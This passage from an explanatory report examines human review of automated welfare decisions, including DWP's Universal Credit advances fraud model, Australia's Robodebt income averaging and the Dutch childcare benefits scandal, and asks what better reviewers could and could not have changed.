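Whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply to IPIC depends on those facts and on what follows from a recommendation. If an official reads the file and makes a separate decision about removing someone from the country, the tool has mainly determined whose case comes first. But if accepting the recommendation starts the action and officials rarely read the file, the department would probably have to give people the safeguards. The department's point about training does not settle whether the tool profiles people,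 because the Polish system also used fixed rules with no machine learning and clearly evaluated people.

### Hiding the score from the reviewer

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. The model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent and sends the riskiest to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee is not told the risk rating or that the model sent the case. DWP also sends employees some requests that the model rated low-risk.

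Hiding the score from reviewers should reduce automation bias, because they can't defer to a score they haven't seen. It is also in some tension with the ICO's criteria, which expect reviewers to understand the system's outputs and limits. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists the required training as "N/A". That would be a serious gap if officials saw the fraud score, but it matters less when they assess the evidence without it. Reviewers may still guess that a referred request is suspicious. The record also doesn't show how long a review takes, because DWP withholds the scale of the tool's use.

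DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard". Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives figures on the results of that review for the year to March 2025. The table compares age groups with people aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals with UK nationals. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Likelihood that the model referred a request | Likelihood that staff refused a referred request |
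|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65, but staff refused their referred requests 42% less often. So the reviewers corrected many of the model's errors by approving requests it had wrongly treated as risky, but they could not undo the referral itself. DWP puts the typical delay at one day. According to the National Audit Office's summary, *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the groups the model over-referred were also more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence.

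The nationality figures alone can't show whether the model is biased, because DWP counts a referral as correct whenever the reviewer refuses payment. By that measure, referrals were correct about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. This is evidence against a biased model if the reviewers were right, but a biased model could produce the same figures if reviewers were harsher on foreign claimants. DWP would need a second, independent check of a sample of refusals to tell these explanations apart.

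DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal but promised to retrain the model. An earlier internal analysis, which Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information law, had also found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

The model's benefits look modest. Schofield (2025), DWP's top official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that staff had refused about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, and that this had directly saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per refusal. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the refusals at about 2,300 a year, under 0.2% of advances. Schofield attributes a much larger indirect saving to the department's fraud controls as a whole.

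The override rate is unknown because DWP has not said how many requests the model referred. If it referred 10,000 in those three years, staff refused 70% of them. If it referred 100,000, they refused 7%, and most of the people under suspicion were honest. DWP's statement that the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection does not help much in estimating the rate. If 1% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 3% of referred requests would be, and 97% would be genuine.

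Refusals under this system are probably not solely automated, provided that staff really examine the evidence. DWP says the model makes no automated decisions, but its own assessment mentions requests that are "approved automatically", and those not flagged by a fraud control are usually paid the same day. Automatically approving money someone needs could well be a significant, solely automated decision. The safeguards would then formally apply, although few people would want to contest a payment.

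Outside scrutiny has not gone much further. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. It closed the matter in August after DWP showed it classified information, and accepted that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). That leaves open why the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, because other data can be linked to nationality. The public cannot examine the evidence.

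DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee again in July about the model's effectiveness, and the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) in September. The department is also extending the approach, and in November it was testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions (IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026)). Around 6,000 staff already work on these reviews, so here too the burden on honest claimants will depend on how many claims the model selects.

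### Robodebt and the removal of human checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest case of harm after a government took people out of a process. It began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. To find benefit recipients who had under-reported their earnings, the government compared the fortnightly earnings they had declared with the annual income in their tax records.

The central mistake was income averaging. Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses the job and correctly reports no income during 16 fortnights on benefits. The tax record contains only the annual total of A$13,000. The software divides this by 26 and treats the resulting A$500 as unreported income in each of the 16 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates a debt of A$3,200, although the student owes nothing.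 This method is unfair to people whose earnings vary, such as the claimant with irregular warehouse shifts.

Before Robodebt, officials sometimes used averaging, but they normally examined a discrepancy first and could ask the employer for payroll records. Robodebt shifted that work to the recipient. The agency sent a letter asking the recipient to confirm or correct the income online. If they did not reply, or could not find old payslips, the software could apply the average and raise a debt without an official checking it. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

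In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion. The government had claimed this money from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It had stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient.

The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging would need new legislation, but the proposal to the cabinet did not mention this. Staff also objected, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who told senior managers in 2017 that the process was producing wrong debts. The managers did not act on her warnings.

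People could ask for a review, and from 2017 members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averages did not prove them. The department did not appeal against those decisions or change its practice, so each decision helped only the person who had asked for the review.

Australia had no ban on solely automated decisions. Under the GDPR, a debt that software raised without an official's involvement would have been unlawful unless legislation authorised the automation and provided safeguards. Such a ban might have forced the government to legislate, and lawyers and members of parliament might then have examined the method. But the ban would not have made averaging lawful, and an official could have complied with it by doing the same calculation by hand and signing the letter, even though the person did not owe the money.

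### Human investigation in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud. An official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official was not told why the model had given an application a high score.

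The model was not the only way parents got into trouble. A special fraud team also investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of parents because of suspicions about their agency. In the best-known case, in 2014, the authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven.

Strict rules caused much of the harm once a family was under investigation. If a parent received €9,000 towards childcare that cost €10,000, but could prove only €800 of the €1,000 she had to pay herself, the authority could reclaim the full €9,000. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Some lost their homes or fell into debts that lasted for years.

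*Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee's December 2020 report on the scandal, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The country's highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing recovery until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed a more proportionate approach. The government resigned in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

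A ban on solely automated decisions would probably not have stopped this, because officials investigated the families, asked for documents and signed the decisions, and they had far more than 63 seconds to do so. The data protection authority imposed its fines for unlawful and discriminatory use of data, not for solely automated decisions. Under SCHUFA, a high score was arguably decisive wherever it nearly always led to a recovery, but that argument would not help the parents whom the fraud team selected by hand.

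### What a better reviewer could have changed

These failures call for different remedies. When no official looks at a case, as with many Robodebt notices, the obvious remedy is to restore review by an official before the decision takes effect. In Robodebt, this would have worked only if the official had obtained payslips or payroll data, because the tax record alone could not show when the person had worked.

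When officials have no time or information, as in Poland, another approval step achieves nothing. The Allegheny experience suggests giving officials the original records, time to read them and practice deciding cases unaided. Hiding the score, as DWP does, may also help, but the official must then assess every file from the beginning.

Neither approach protects people from an official who carries out an unlawful or unjust policy. Dutch officials could have spent twice as long on each family and still reclaimed the full €9,000. Robodebt had the same problem, in addition to its missing human checks. If the council's policy of stopping housing benefit on suspicion alone were contrary to benefits law, a careful official with 15 minutes per claim would still be applying an unlawful policy. Only someone with power over the policy could stop it, such as a minister, a court, or a lawyer whose advice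 managers cannot ignore. The ICO's criteria cover whether a reviewer can change an individual decision, and a reviewer can meet all of them without being able to question the rule behind it.

An authority could still make better use of what its reviewers notice. Taylor's warnings and the tribunal's rulings contained the information needed to end Robodebt years earlier. A rule requiring managers to stop a system and investigate after a certain number of successful appeals might have been more effective than checking each case.

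### Why scandals are a poor sample

Nobody can tell from these cases how often human oversight fails. Suppose 50 authorities use fraud scores, and reviewers at five of them fail badly. If journalists and inquiries examine only those five, every published case is a failure, although reviewers fail badly at only 10% of the authorities.

Some failures also remain hidden. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that technical faults like Allegheny's are common, but that organisations are much less often open about them. The county also gave them its data, and an authority that does this may be better run than most, so this favourable case may be as unrepresentative as the scandals.

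Inquiries are also better at finding reviewers' wrong decisions than their right ones, because a family that lost its childcare benefit can testify, while a family whose file an official closed after a phone call may never have known it was under suspicion. Estimating how much difference reviewers make requires checking a random sample of all cases, including those that drew no complaint. DWP already sends some low-risk requests to its reviewers at random, so it could do this by having a second official independently decide a sample of the same requests.
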